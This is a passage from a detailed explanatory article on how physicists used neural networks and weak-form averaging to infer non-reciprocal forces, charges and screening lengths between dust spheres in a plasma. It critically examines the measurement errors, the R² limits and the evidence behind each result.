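or 5.3 mm/s² for σ = 5 µm. That is 93 times less than with the three-point formula. The same calculation for the velocity gives an error of 0.07 mm/s, which changes the drag term by less than 0.1 mm/s².

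For a window of many steps, the noise in the acceleration is approximately

σ × √(720 Δ / T⁵)

so it depends very strongly on the window's length. With a fixed window, more volumes per second now reduce the noise, because more positions go into each average. The cost of a longer window is that it averages away rapid motion. The table gives the noise for σ = 5 µm and the share of an oscillation's acceleration that remains in the average.

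| Method | Noise (mm/s²) | Share kept at 2 cycles per second | Share kept at 25 cycles per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point formula | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| Weak form, 8 steps (40 ms) | 27 | 99.6% | 46% |
| Weak form, 16 steps (80 ms) | 5.3 | 98% | 3% |
| Weak form, 32 steps (160 ms) | 1.0 | 93% | 0.2% |

The window of 16 steps suits the horizontal motion well. It keeps 96% of an oscillation even at 3 cycles per second.

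The network calculates the force at each time step from the spheres' positions at that step, and the computer then averages these forces with the same weights as the acceleration. Both sides of the equation therefore lose the same 2 to 4%, so the learned forces do not come out too weak. This is the advantage over smoothing the paths and then differentiating them, which would reduce the accelerations but not the forces.

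The averaging also helps when two spheres pass close to each other. At a relative speed of 20 mm per second, their separation could change by 1.6 mm within one window, enough to cover most of the range over which they noticeably repel each other. A single average can't show how strong the force was at each distance, but the windows overlap, each starting one volume after the last, and the network has to fit them all with one force law.

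### Why the network learned only horizontal forces

The spheres bob up and down up to 25 times a second. At that rate, the 80-millisecond window contains two full cycles, so the upward and downward accelerations nearly cancel. The remaining 3% of the acceleration has the wrong sign because the cancellation slightly overshoots, even though motion near the middle of the window counts for more than the rest.

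A shorter window would keep more of the vertical motion, but it would not make the vertical forces between spheres easy to measure. In the most active recording, the vertical motion had a standard deviation of 0.12 mm, which at 25 cycles per second means typical accelerations of about 3,000 mm/s². Gravity and the vertical electric field, which are about 100 times stronger than the other forces, cause nearly all of this acceleration. The forces between spheres would produce only about 30 mm/s² vertically. With a window of eight steps, position errors of 5 µm produce noise of 27 mm/s², and height errors are probably larger than 5 µm.

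A network could also fit the vertical acceleration well without learning anything about how the spheres push each other up or down. If the confinement is 100 times stronger than everything else, it accounts for about 99.99% of the variation in that acceleration, so a network that learned only the confinement could score above 0.999.

Yu suggests in the thesis that a camera taking 20,000 images per second could make vertical forces measurable, since it would allow 500 sweeps per second with 40 slices each. One cycle of a 25 Hz oscillation would then span 20 volumes instead of eight. By the formula above, the noise in a 40-millisecond window would fall to about 19 mm/s², but the network would still have to describe the confinement with an error well below 1%.

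A sphere's bobbing frequency is clear from its Fourier spectrum, even without measuring vertical forces. Yu combined this frequency with the charges found from the horizontal forces to estimate the vertical electric field.

### R² and its ceiling

Yu and colleagues measure the quality of the fit with

R² = 1 − RSS/TSS

TSS is the mean square of the measured accelerations, and RSS is the mean square of the difference between those accelerations and the network's predictions. Both use the weak-form averages along x and y from a part of the recording held out from training. An R² of 0.99 means the typical error is √0.01, or 10%, of the typical acceleration.

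Even a network that knew the forces perfectly could not reach 1, because it cannot predict random errors in the measured acceleration. If the true accelerations have a root-mean-square size A and the noise has a standard deviation N, the highest R² it could expect is

A² / (A² + N²)

With the three-point formula and position errors of 5 µm, N is 490 mm/s², so the ceiling for A = 350 mm/s² is only 0.34. The next table gives the ceilings with the weak form for the typical accelerations estimated above.

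| Random error in each position | Noise (mm/s²) | Ceiling if A = 150 mm/s² | Ceiling if A = 350 mm/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 µm | 5.3 | 0.999 | 0.9998 |
| 10 µm | 11 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 25 µm | 26 | 0.97 | 0.994 |
| 50 µm | 53 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

These figures leave out the effect of position errors on the predicted forces, so the true ceilings are slightly lower. For example, when two small spheres are half a millimetre apart, the fitted force changes by about 5% for every 10 µm change in separation. Errors of 5 µm in each position therefore produce a random force error of nearly 4% at each time step, which the averaging reduces to just over 1%.

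The group's simulation offers a rough check, because its position errors were 5 µm by design, and the network scored 0.9989 on it.

### Resolution and random error

The random error in each position must have been smaller than the stated horizontal resolution of 50 µm, the width of a pixel. According to the table, errors of 50 µm would limit R² to 0.89 in the recording of nine spheres, but R² was above 0.99 in all five recordings.

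R² also puts a limit on the position error. For R² to exceed 0.99 in that recording, the random horizontal error must be below about 14 µm if the typical frequency is 2 cycles per second, or 31 µm if it is 3. The recording's actual score of 0.995 lowers these limits to 10 and 22 µm. These are upper limits because the calculation attributes the whole mismatch to position errors and none of it to the network.

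The recording of 15 spheres sets a weaker limit on the position errors, because its accelerations are larger and the same noise matters less. At 3 cycles per second, its score would be possible even with errors of 50 µm. But the same camera and software produced both recordings, so the stricter limit from the other recording probably applies to both.

R² constrains only errors that change from one volume to the next. If the software placed a sphere 50 µm too far to the left throughout a recording, its calculated acceleration would still be correct. An error in the number of millimetres per pixel, which only the calibration protects against, would be more harmful. If every horizontal distance were 2% too long, every horizontal acceleration would be 2% too large, and the network would learn horizontal forces that were 2% too strong with the same R².

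Pixel locking behaves more like a random error. A sphere moving at 40 mm per second crosses four pixels between volumes, so it lands at a different place within a pixel each time, and the error changes almost unpredictably. Near a turning point, where the sphere moves slowly along x or y, the error can persist for several volumes, and averaging removes less of it.

The weak form also suppresses any small parallax error that remains after correction. Without any correction, a sphere 3 mm from the centre that bobs by 0.17 mm would appear to move sideways by 0.001 mm, 25 times a second. This apparent motion corresponds to an acceleration of 24 mm/s², which the 80-millisecond window reduces to less than 1 mm/s².

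### Errors in height

The network receives each sphere's height at every time step, so it can account for the bobbing within a window before the computer averages the horizontal forces.

The random error in height must also be much smaller than the stated vertical resolution of 100 µm. In the recording of 18 spheres, the measured vertical motion had a standard deviation of only 33 µm. This includes the tracking errors, so they cannot typically have been larger than that. *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* estimates an error of 16 µm for slices 0.2 mm apart. If the error is proportional to the spacing, it would be about 8 µm in the training recordings, whose slices were 0.1 mm apart.

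Even an 8 µm error may matter, because the forces depend steeply on height. Yu and colleagues found that the repulsion between two small spheres at the same height, half a millimetre apart, more than doubles over 0.2 mm of height. A height error of 10 µm therefore corresponds to a force change of at least 3.5%, and an error of 100 µm to more than 40%.

Random errors in an input make its effect look weaker than it is. The network is trained on inexact heights, so the force it learns at each height is a mix of the forces at neighbouring heights. For a straight-line relationship, the learned slope is too shallow by the fraction e²/s², where e is the random error and s is the standard deviation of the measured heights. With e = 8 µm, the slope would be 6% too shallow in the calmest recording, where s = 33 µm, and less than 1% too shallow in the most active one, where s = 120 µm. With e = 16 µm,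 it would be 24% and 2% too shallow, respectively.

Those percentages are too optimistic for the fastest bobbing. They would be right only if the window reduced the effects of real height changes and random height errors equally. It does reduce both random errors and the effect of bobbing at 15 cycles per second to 31% of their original size. But at 25 cycles per second, it reduces the rapid changes that bobbing causes in the horizontal force to a few per cent, well below what remains of the errors. The network must therefore learn the effect of height mainly from slower changes, such as gradual shifts in a sphere's height or in the strength of its bobbing. As a result, the recordings contain less information about height than one would expect from thousands of volumes.

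A network could get how the forces between spheres depend on height badly wrong and still have an R² above 0.99. Suppose that these forces supply half of the typical acceleration in the recording of 18 spheres, and that a network treats every sphere as if it stayed at its average height. The heights vary by 0.033 mm, so its interaction forces would typically be wrong by about 11%, or 6% of the total acceleration. This would lower R² by only 0.003, and by less once the averaging had removed the rapid part of the error.

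Random errors would flatten the force's dependence on height, so they are a poor explanation for a force that doubles over 0.2 mm, and the true increase may well be steeper. A mistake in the height calibration could make the increase look either steeper or more gradual than it is. If the true sweep were 5% deeper than the software assumed, the force would double over 0.21 mm instead of 0.20 mm.

Random errors barely affect the size identifier, which is a sphere's average height over the whole recording. Averaging 9,880 independent errors of 8 µm leaves an error of 8/√9,880, or less than 0.1 µm. Even the two nearly identical spheres, with average heights of 0.234 and 0.232 mm, differ by 2 µm, which is 20 times as much. A slow drift in the plasma would not average out, but it would move all the spheres up or down together and largely preserve their order.

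### Protection against tracking mistakes

Occasionally the software misplaces a sphere by much more than the usual few micrometres, for instance when two spots merge. An error of 0.3 mm in a single volume produces a false acceleration of up to 24,000 mm/s² in the three-point formula. The weak form reduces this to 150 mm/s² at most, but the error affects all 17 windows that contain the bad position.

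Training normally minimizes the sum of the squared errors, so one error ten times as large as another counts 100 times as much. A few bad positions could then pull the learned forces away from the values that fit the rest of the recording. Yu and colleagues used the Huber loss instead. It treats an error x as

x²/2 if |x| is at most δ

δ × (|x| − δ/2) if |x| is greater than δ

Beyond the threshold δ, the penalty grows linearly with the error instead of with its square. An error of ten times the threshold counts 19 times as much as an error at the threshold, compared with 100 times under a squared penalty.

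The researchers set the Huber loss threshold, δ, to a quarter of the root-mean-square acceleration, a choice they describe as arbitrary. At an R² of 0.99, the typical error is a tenth of that acceleration, so the loss gives less weight to errors more than 2.5 times the typical size. For accelerations of 350 mm/s², the threshold would be about 88 mm/s², and the worst windows around the misplaced sphere would exceed it. But R² squares every error, so tracking mistakes in the test data lower the score in full.

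The Huber loss works best against mistakes that last for one or a few volumes. When the software swaps two spheres, each path jumps suddenly, which disturbs the acceleration for 80 milliseconds. After that, the paths are smooth and the accelerations are correct, but each is assigned to the wrong sphere. Giving less weight to large errors cannot restore the right size identifier.

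## Training the neural network and testing the forces it found

In symbols, the equation that Yu and colleagues fitted to the horizontal motion of each sphere is

aᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ + eᵢ − γᵢ vᵢ

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the acceleration and velocity of sphere i, fᵢⱼ is the reduced force that sphere j exerts on it, nᵢⱼ is the direction from j to i, and γᵢ is the drag coefficient. The reduced force from the surroundings, eᵢ, includes the effects of the electric field that confines the cloud and the swirling ions that push it around.

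A separate small neural network calculates each of f, e and γ, for which the physicists wrote no formulas. The computer trains all three networks together until the sum of their outputs matches the measured accelerations.

| Network | Inputs | Output | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Horizontal distance between two spheres, both heights, both size identifiers | Reduced force times distance | 2,337 |
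| Environment | x, y, height and size identifier of one sphere | Reduced force along x and y | 658 |
| Drag | Size identifier of one sphere | Drag coefficient | 321 |

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The interaction network has three layers of 32 neurons, the environment network three layers of 16, and the drag network two layers of 16. Yu first tried 64 neurons per layer in the interaction network, but found that 32 worked as well and ran faster. Yu also reports that changing such settings changed R² by only about 0.001. One type of curve was used because of a typing error ("elu" for "relu") and was kept because it worked equally well.

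The model has some physics built in before training. The horizontal force between two spheres must point along the line between them, which is correct if each ion wake hangs straight below its sphere. The magnet makes the ions swirl, so the wakes must tilt a little, but Shu and colleagues estimate that the ions move downward orders of magnitude faster than they swirl. The model also assumes that the interaction depends on how far apart two spheres are horizontally, not on where the pair is in the chamber, and that the forces from different neighbours add up.

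### Keeping the three forces apart

Training compares only the sum of the forces with the acceleration, so the networks could get the sum right but the individual forces wrong. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues gave each network as few inputs as possible. Only the environment network receives a sphere's x and y coordinates, and it receives no information about neighbouring spheres. The interaction network receives the distance between two spheres but not their position in the chamber.

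Some ambiguity remains in how the force is divided between the networks. If the interaction network added a small repulsion of k times the distance between every pair in a cloud of N identical spheres, the extra force on each sphere would add up to Nk times its distance from the cloud's centre of mass. A slightly stronger confinement would cancel this exactly, unless the centre of mass moved. Drag can similarly be confused with forces from the surroundings. If every sphere circled at the same steady rate, its velocity would depend only on its position, and the environment network could supply the whole drag force. The irregular motion of the stirred cloud helps separate these contributions.

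All three networks need the size identifier because a large and a small sphere in the same place accelerate differently. A sphere's average height works better than an arbitrary label would, because similar spheres get similar values. The interaction network can then apply what it learns from one small sphere to the others, instead of learning a separate force for each of the 210 ordered pairs in a cloud of 15 spheres.

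This is also why a tracking mistake does so much damage. If the software swaps the identities of two of the 15 spheres, 27 of the 105 pairs include a mislabeled sphere. Yu and colleagues consider such mistakes a greater obstacle to studying larger clouds than computing time, which grows with the square of the number of spheres. Training typically took two to three hours on a desktop computer.

### Is there enough data?

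The three networks together contain 3,316 adjustable numbers. The recording of 15 spheres has 9,880 volumes, 9,864 of which can be the centre of a 16-step averaging window. Each of those 9,864 volumes gives two horizontal accelerations per sphere, for a total of about 296,000, or about 90 for each adjustable number.

But these accelerations are far from independent, since neighbouring windows share 16 of their 17 positions. Windows that did not overlap would give about 18,500 accelerations, or between five and six per adjustable number. Even those would be related, because a sphere that circles twice a second takes about six windows to complete a circle. The networks could therefore fit some of the noise, and a good fit to the training data would prove little.

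The ten-part test for drift, known as ten-fold cross-validation, also checks for this, because it scores each model on the tenth of the recording left out of its training. Yu and colleagues divided the recordings in time order, so each test for the 15 spheres covered about 4.9 continuous seconds. If they had picked test windows at random, nearly every one would have had an almost identical neighbour in the training data.

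| Spheres | Pressure (Pa) | Vertical motion (mm) | Horizontal motion (mm) | Test R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.060 | 0.96 | 0.9949 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 0.9921 | 9% |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.082 | 1.14 | 0.9912 | 9% |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 2.24 | 0.9919 | 9% |
| 18 | 1.20 | 0.033 | 1.38 | 0.9963 | 6% |

The motions are standard deviations, averaged over the spheres. The last column is √(1 − R²).

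The tests do not show whether the networks would work for a different cloud, because the test data come from the same spheres in the same plasma.

### What "99% accuracy" means

The 99% in news reports is the R² for the total acceleration. It is consistent with the typical errors of 6 to 9% in the table, and it does not show that each of the three forces is right.

Drag is the clearest example. For a 9.46 µm sphere at 1 Pa that circles twice a second, drag is only about a tenth of the acceleration. If the drag network were wrong by 10%, R² would fall by about 0.0001, too little to notice.

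Yu opens the thesis with a similar warning from astronomy. Epicycles, an ancient scheme of circles moving on circles, predicted the positions of the planets very well, so the predictions alone could not show that the scheme was wrong to put the Earth at the centre.

### Two ways to weigh a sphere

The main check on the separate forces is to calculate each sphere's mass twice. One calculation takes γ from the drag network, uses Epstein's law to get the sphere's diameter, and then uses the density of the plastic to get its mass.

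The other mass estimate comes from the interaction network. When two spheres are at the same height, their forces on each other should be equal and opposite, so any difference between their accelerations comes from their masses. For one pair in the 15-sphere recording, Yu and colleagues had to multiply one curve of reduced force against distance by 2.6 to match the other, so the ratio of the masses is 2.6. They fitted all the pairs in a recording together to find each sphere's mass and charge.

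This second method gives only ratios. The reduced force is proportional to qᵢqⱼ/mᵢ, so dividing all the masses by four and all the charges by two would leave it unchanged. To set the scale, the physicists required the largest spheres to have an average mass of 1.65 nanograms, the manufacturer's figure. An error in that figure would change all the interaction masses by the same factor. The microscope measurements by Méndez Harper and colleagues cannot rule out such an error, because they were of the smaller 9.46 µm spheres.

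The two masses agreed closely in all five recordings. This is stronger evidence than R² because the mass depends on the cube of the diameter, so a 10% error in the drag coefficient would make the mass from drag wrong by roughly 30%.

The agreement also supports the assumption that unequal spheres at the same height push each other equally hard. If a large sphere's wake were stronger in proportion to its charge, the forces would differ even at equal heights, and the mass ratios would be wrong.

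### A test with known forces

Nobody knows the true forces in the real cloud, so Yu and colleagues also simulated a cloud. The simulation included 15 spheres with an average diameter of 10 µm, a slightly lopsided confining force, a swirling force and a wake beneath each sphere. They made charge proportional to diameter at any height, as simple theory requires, and used one screening length for all spheres.

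| Quantity | In the simulation | Recovered from the paths |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent p in charge ∝ massᵖ | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Charge | Set by the program | 5–10% too low |
| Screening length | 0.80 mm | 0.48–0.52 mm |

In the simulation, the masses inferred from drag and from interactions were both close to the true values. The test R² was 0.9989, so the model left about 0.1% of the variation unexplained, compared with 0.4 to 0.9% in the real recordings. The real tracking errors may have been larger than the 5 µm added in the simulation, or the real forces may include something the three networks leave out.

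The screening length was 35 to 40% too short. The error arises because the physicists fit the interaction network's output with the standard formula for screened repulsion, which does not include a wake. The network's own force was within 10% of the true one.

A simplified calculation shows why a wake makes the fitted length too short. Suppose the wake is a point 0.2 mm below each sphere with half the sphere's charge, and the true screening length is 0.80 mm. For two spheres at the same height, the wake cancels 28% of the sideways repulsion when they are 0.3 mm apart and 47% when they are 1.2 mm apart. The net force therefore falls faster with distance than the repulsion alone. Matching the standard formula to the net force at those two distances gives a screening length of about 0.58 mm.

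The simulation shows that the method can recover forces of the kind the physicists assumed, but it cannot test those assumptions, because the simulated forces also act between pairs of particles and add together.

### Repulsion, attraction and height

The clearest result is the non-reciprocal force. Yu and colleagues calculated it for two nearly identical small spheres in the 15-sphere recording, so a difference in mass cannot explain it. When one sphere is 0.15 mm higher than the other, the forces on them differ noticeably if they are less than about 0.6 mm apart horizontally. At the shortest distance, the repulsion on the upper sphere is about twice that on the lower one. When the height difference is 0.30 mm, the lower sphere is attracted to the upper one, while the upper one is still repelled. Both results are consistent with a positive wake under each sphere.

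The two calculated forces match when the spheres are at equal heights, but this is expected because their size identifiers differ by only 0.002 mm. As Yu points out, if two spheres have the same height and size identifier, the interaction network receives the same inputs for both forces and must give the same answer. The pair with a mass ratio of 2.6 is a better test, because nothing in the network forces those two curves to have the same shape.

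The repulsion doubles over 0.2 mm of height, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to the extra charge on spheres deeper in the plasma sheath. In the thesis, the charge stops changing at about 0.26 mm on the analysis's height scale, and Yu takes this point as the upper edge of the sheath.

### Screening that depends on size

Yu and colleagues could not fit the forces with the single screening length that the textbook formula requires for all pairs. At the same height, the fitted length was almost three times as long for two large spheres as for two small ones.

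The fitting method alone is unlikely to have made the fitted screening length vary with sphere size. In the simulations, every sphere had the same true screening length, and the fitted lengths differed by only 8%. But the simulated wakes also all had the same strength relative to the sphere's charge. If that relative strength varies with size in real wakes, the fitted length will vary too, even if the plasma screens every charge equally. The physicists favour this explanation. They expected electrons to screen charges over 1 to 2 mm, and they warn readers to interpret the fitted length with care. The thesis and an older version of the paper put less weight on the wakes.

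The "screening length" here describes how quickly the combined force of a sphere and its wake falls off. The formula does not fit that force perfectly, and the mismatch is visible in the published graphs. The large spheres' screening length may also be near the limit of what the fit can reliably measure. The small pair has a fitted length of 0.42 mm at a slightly greater height. If it is similar at the height of the comparison, the large pair's is more than 1 mm. Yu notes that the fit cannot reliably measure a screening length above 1.2 mm, the longest distance it includes.

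Yu and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which Carstensen, Greiner and Piel had already found that the screening length increased with particle size. They had studied small vibrations, whereas the Emory result comes from forces over a range of distances.

### Charge that grows faster than expected

In simple theory, a particle's charge is proportional to its diameter, and therefore to the 1/3 power of its mass. Yu and colleagues fitted charge ∝ massᵖ to each recording and found that p ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure.

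In simple theory, the largest spheres have 1.6 times the charge of the smallest. With p = 0.30 the ratio would be 1.5, and with p = 0.80 it would be 3.1.

The news summary, that charge is not proportional to size, therefore needs qualifying. Larger spheres carried more charge in every recording. The lowest exponent, 0.30, agrees with the theory, especially since the method gave 0.31 in a simulation where the true value was 0.33. In the recordings with higher exponents, charge grew faster than the diameter, which disagrees with the theory.

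In a 2023 conference abstract, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, Yu, Burton and colleagues announced a single exponent of 0.74 as a new scaling law. The full paper later replaced this value with a range that depends on the conditions.

There is no accepted explanation. The usual theories of particle charging ignore collisions between ions and gas atoms, which become more frequent at higher pressure. But Yu and colleagues point out that these collisions should reduce the charge on larger particles and push p below 1/3, the opposite of what they found.

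#### How well tested are the charges?

Yu and colleagues argue that the correct masses suggest the charges are correct too, but this argument is weak. When two spheres push each other equally hard, the ratio of their reduced forces gives the mass ratio whatever their charges are. In the simulation, the masses were accurate even though the charges were 5 to 10% too low.

Yu's estimate of the vertical electric field provides a better test. It combines the balance of forces at a sphere's resting height with the bobbing frequency, which shows how quickly the electric force changes with height:

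qE = mg

mω² = −d(qE)/dz

Here E is the electric field, z the height and ω the bobbing frequency in radians per second. With the mass and charge from the horizontal forces, the two equations give the field and its slope at each sphere's resting height. The slopes match the change in field from one sphere's height to the next, as they should. They would not match if the charges of large spheres were wrong by a different factor from those of small ones.

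But the thesis shows this test for the 15-sphere recording, which was made at the lowest pressure. Since p rises with pressure, p should be closest to the simple theory in that recording. The same test at 1.20 Pa would be more informative.

#### Pressure or too little bobbing?

The evidence that pressure changes the exponent is weak. The five recordings cover only three pressures, with three recordings at 1.00 Pa and one at each of the others. The number of spheres and the plasma conditions also varied. According to the published graph, the points for 9 and 10 spheres coincide, which suggests that the third point at 1.00 Pa, for 13 spheres, lies elsewhere. Yu writes in the thesis that more data is needed to determine the relationship.

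Vertical motion changed along with pressure, and this could matter more. To compare charges fairly, the physicists calculated all the forces at one height, 0.03 mm on their scale. In the 15-sphere recording, the small spheres in the comparison floated on average 0.20 mm above that height and the large ones almost 0.19 mm below it. Their vertical motion was typically 0.12 mm, so both groups reached that height only occasionally.

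At 1.20 Pa, the typical vertical motion was just 0.033 mm. If the large and small spheres were as far apart in height as in the 15-sphere recording, they would almost never have reached the same height, and the network would have had to extrapolate. Large spheres normally sit deeper, where every sphere collects more charge, so a network that underestimated the effect of depth would attribute some of the extra charge to size. That would make p too high, especially in the calmest recording.

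This error is possible but has not been demonstrated. The recordings of 9 and 10 spheres are evidence against it, because they gave the same exponent although their vertical motion differed considerably (0.060 and 0.10 mm). A simulation with as little vertical motion as the 1.20 Pa recording would help settle the question, as would a recording at that pressure with more vertical motion.

The error bars would not necessarily reveal such a mistake. They show how much the ten cross-validation models differ, and Yu and colleagues state that the error bars do not include any bias in the model. Any two of the ten models also share eight of their nine parts of the training data, so they could easily make the same error.

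### Do the forces really act in pairs?

The model assumes that the force between two spheres does not depend on the other spheres. This assumption can fail in a plasma, because a third sphere may change the charge or the wake of the first two. In a March 2023 conference talk, *Inferring force law in many-particle systems using physics-tailored machine learning*, Yu, Burton and colleagues reported that the model failed in certain regimes dominated by forces among several particles at once. The talk's abstract does not describe those regimes.

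Yu expects the assumption to break down in clouds of thousands of particles, which hold a large share of the plasma's negative charge. The share is modest in small clouds. Fifteen spheres with 10,000 surplus electrons each, spread over 10 × 10 × 1 mm, hold 1.5 × 10¹² electrons per cubic metre, or 2.5 to 7.5% of the electron density measured above the sheath. With 30,000 electrons per sphere, it would be 8 to 23%. These percentages would be higher relative to the electron density in the sheath, which contains fewer free electrons.

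The high R² suggests that forces among three or more spheres were small on average in the five recordings. They could still matter when several spheres come close together, which happens too rarely to affect R² much.

### What later work adds

Later work from the same laboratory supports the non-reciprocal force in a different way. Shu and colleagues studied why small clusters of nearly identical spheres suddenly melt. In their three-sphere cluster, the spheres moved in and out together 7.42 times a second, while the whole cluster bobbed up and down 14.57 times a second, nearly twice as often. Bobbing changes the spheres' charges and therefore how strongly they repel each other. When the repulsion varies at twice the frequency of the in-and-out motion, it can make that motion grow.

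The cluster's average height also oscillated more weakly at about half the bobbing frequency. Equal and opposite forces between the spheres would cancel, so they could not move the cluster as a whole. With wakes, the spheres pull each other downwards more strongly when they move closer together, so the in-and-out motion drives the bobbing in return. Only simulations with wakes reproduced the extra oscillation.

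This is indirect evidence, because the physicists chose the strength and position of the simulated wakes. They also left out the possibility that spheres lose charge when they come close together, which would weaken the upward force from the electric field and could lower the cluster in a similar way.

The explanation worked for clusters of 2, 3 and 7 spheres. The cluster of 18 also melted, but less violently and without the extra oscillation, so the non-reciprocal forces did not drive its melting in this way. Because the spheres in each cluster were nearly identical, the study could not test how charge or screening depends on size.

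Outside Emory, Howe, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma*, note that neural networks are often called black boxes and propose a method that instead produces an equation people can read. The method starts with a list of candidate terms and finds the combination that best fits the motion. It then deletes the terms with small coefficients and repeats the fit until only the important ones remain. Like the Emory group, they use the weak form to cope with noise.

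Yu had already discussed this approach in the thesis. It does very well on simulated data, when the list of terms includes the right ones, but the forces in a real experiment may not match any term the researchers thought to include. Howe and colleagues have so far tested it on simulations of two particles with ordinary screened repulsion, and they cite the Emory results without checking them.

Other researchers do not appear to have published a replication of the experiment or an analysis of the Emory data. Yu and colleagues have put the paths from all five recordings, the simulated paths and the training code on the code-sharing site GitHub, so others could retrain the networks, try different inputs or count how often large and small spheres reach the same height. The paper does not list the camera images among the public data, and without them it would be hard to check whether the tracking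 mixed up any spheres.
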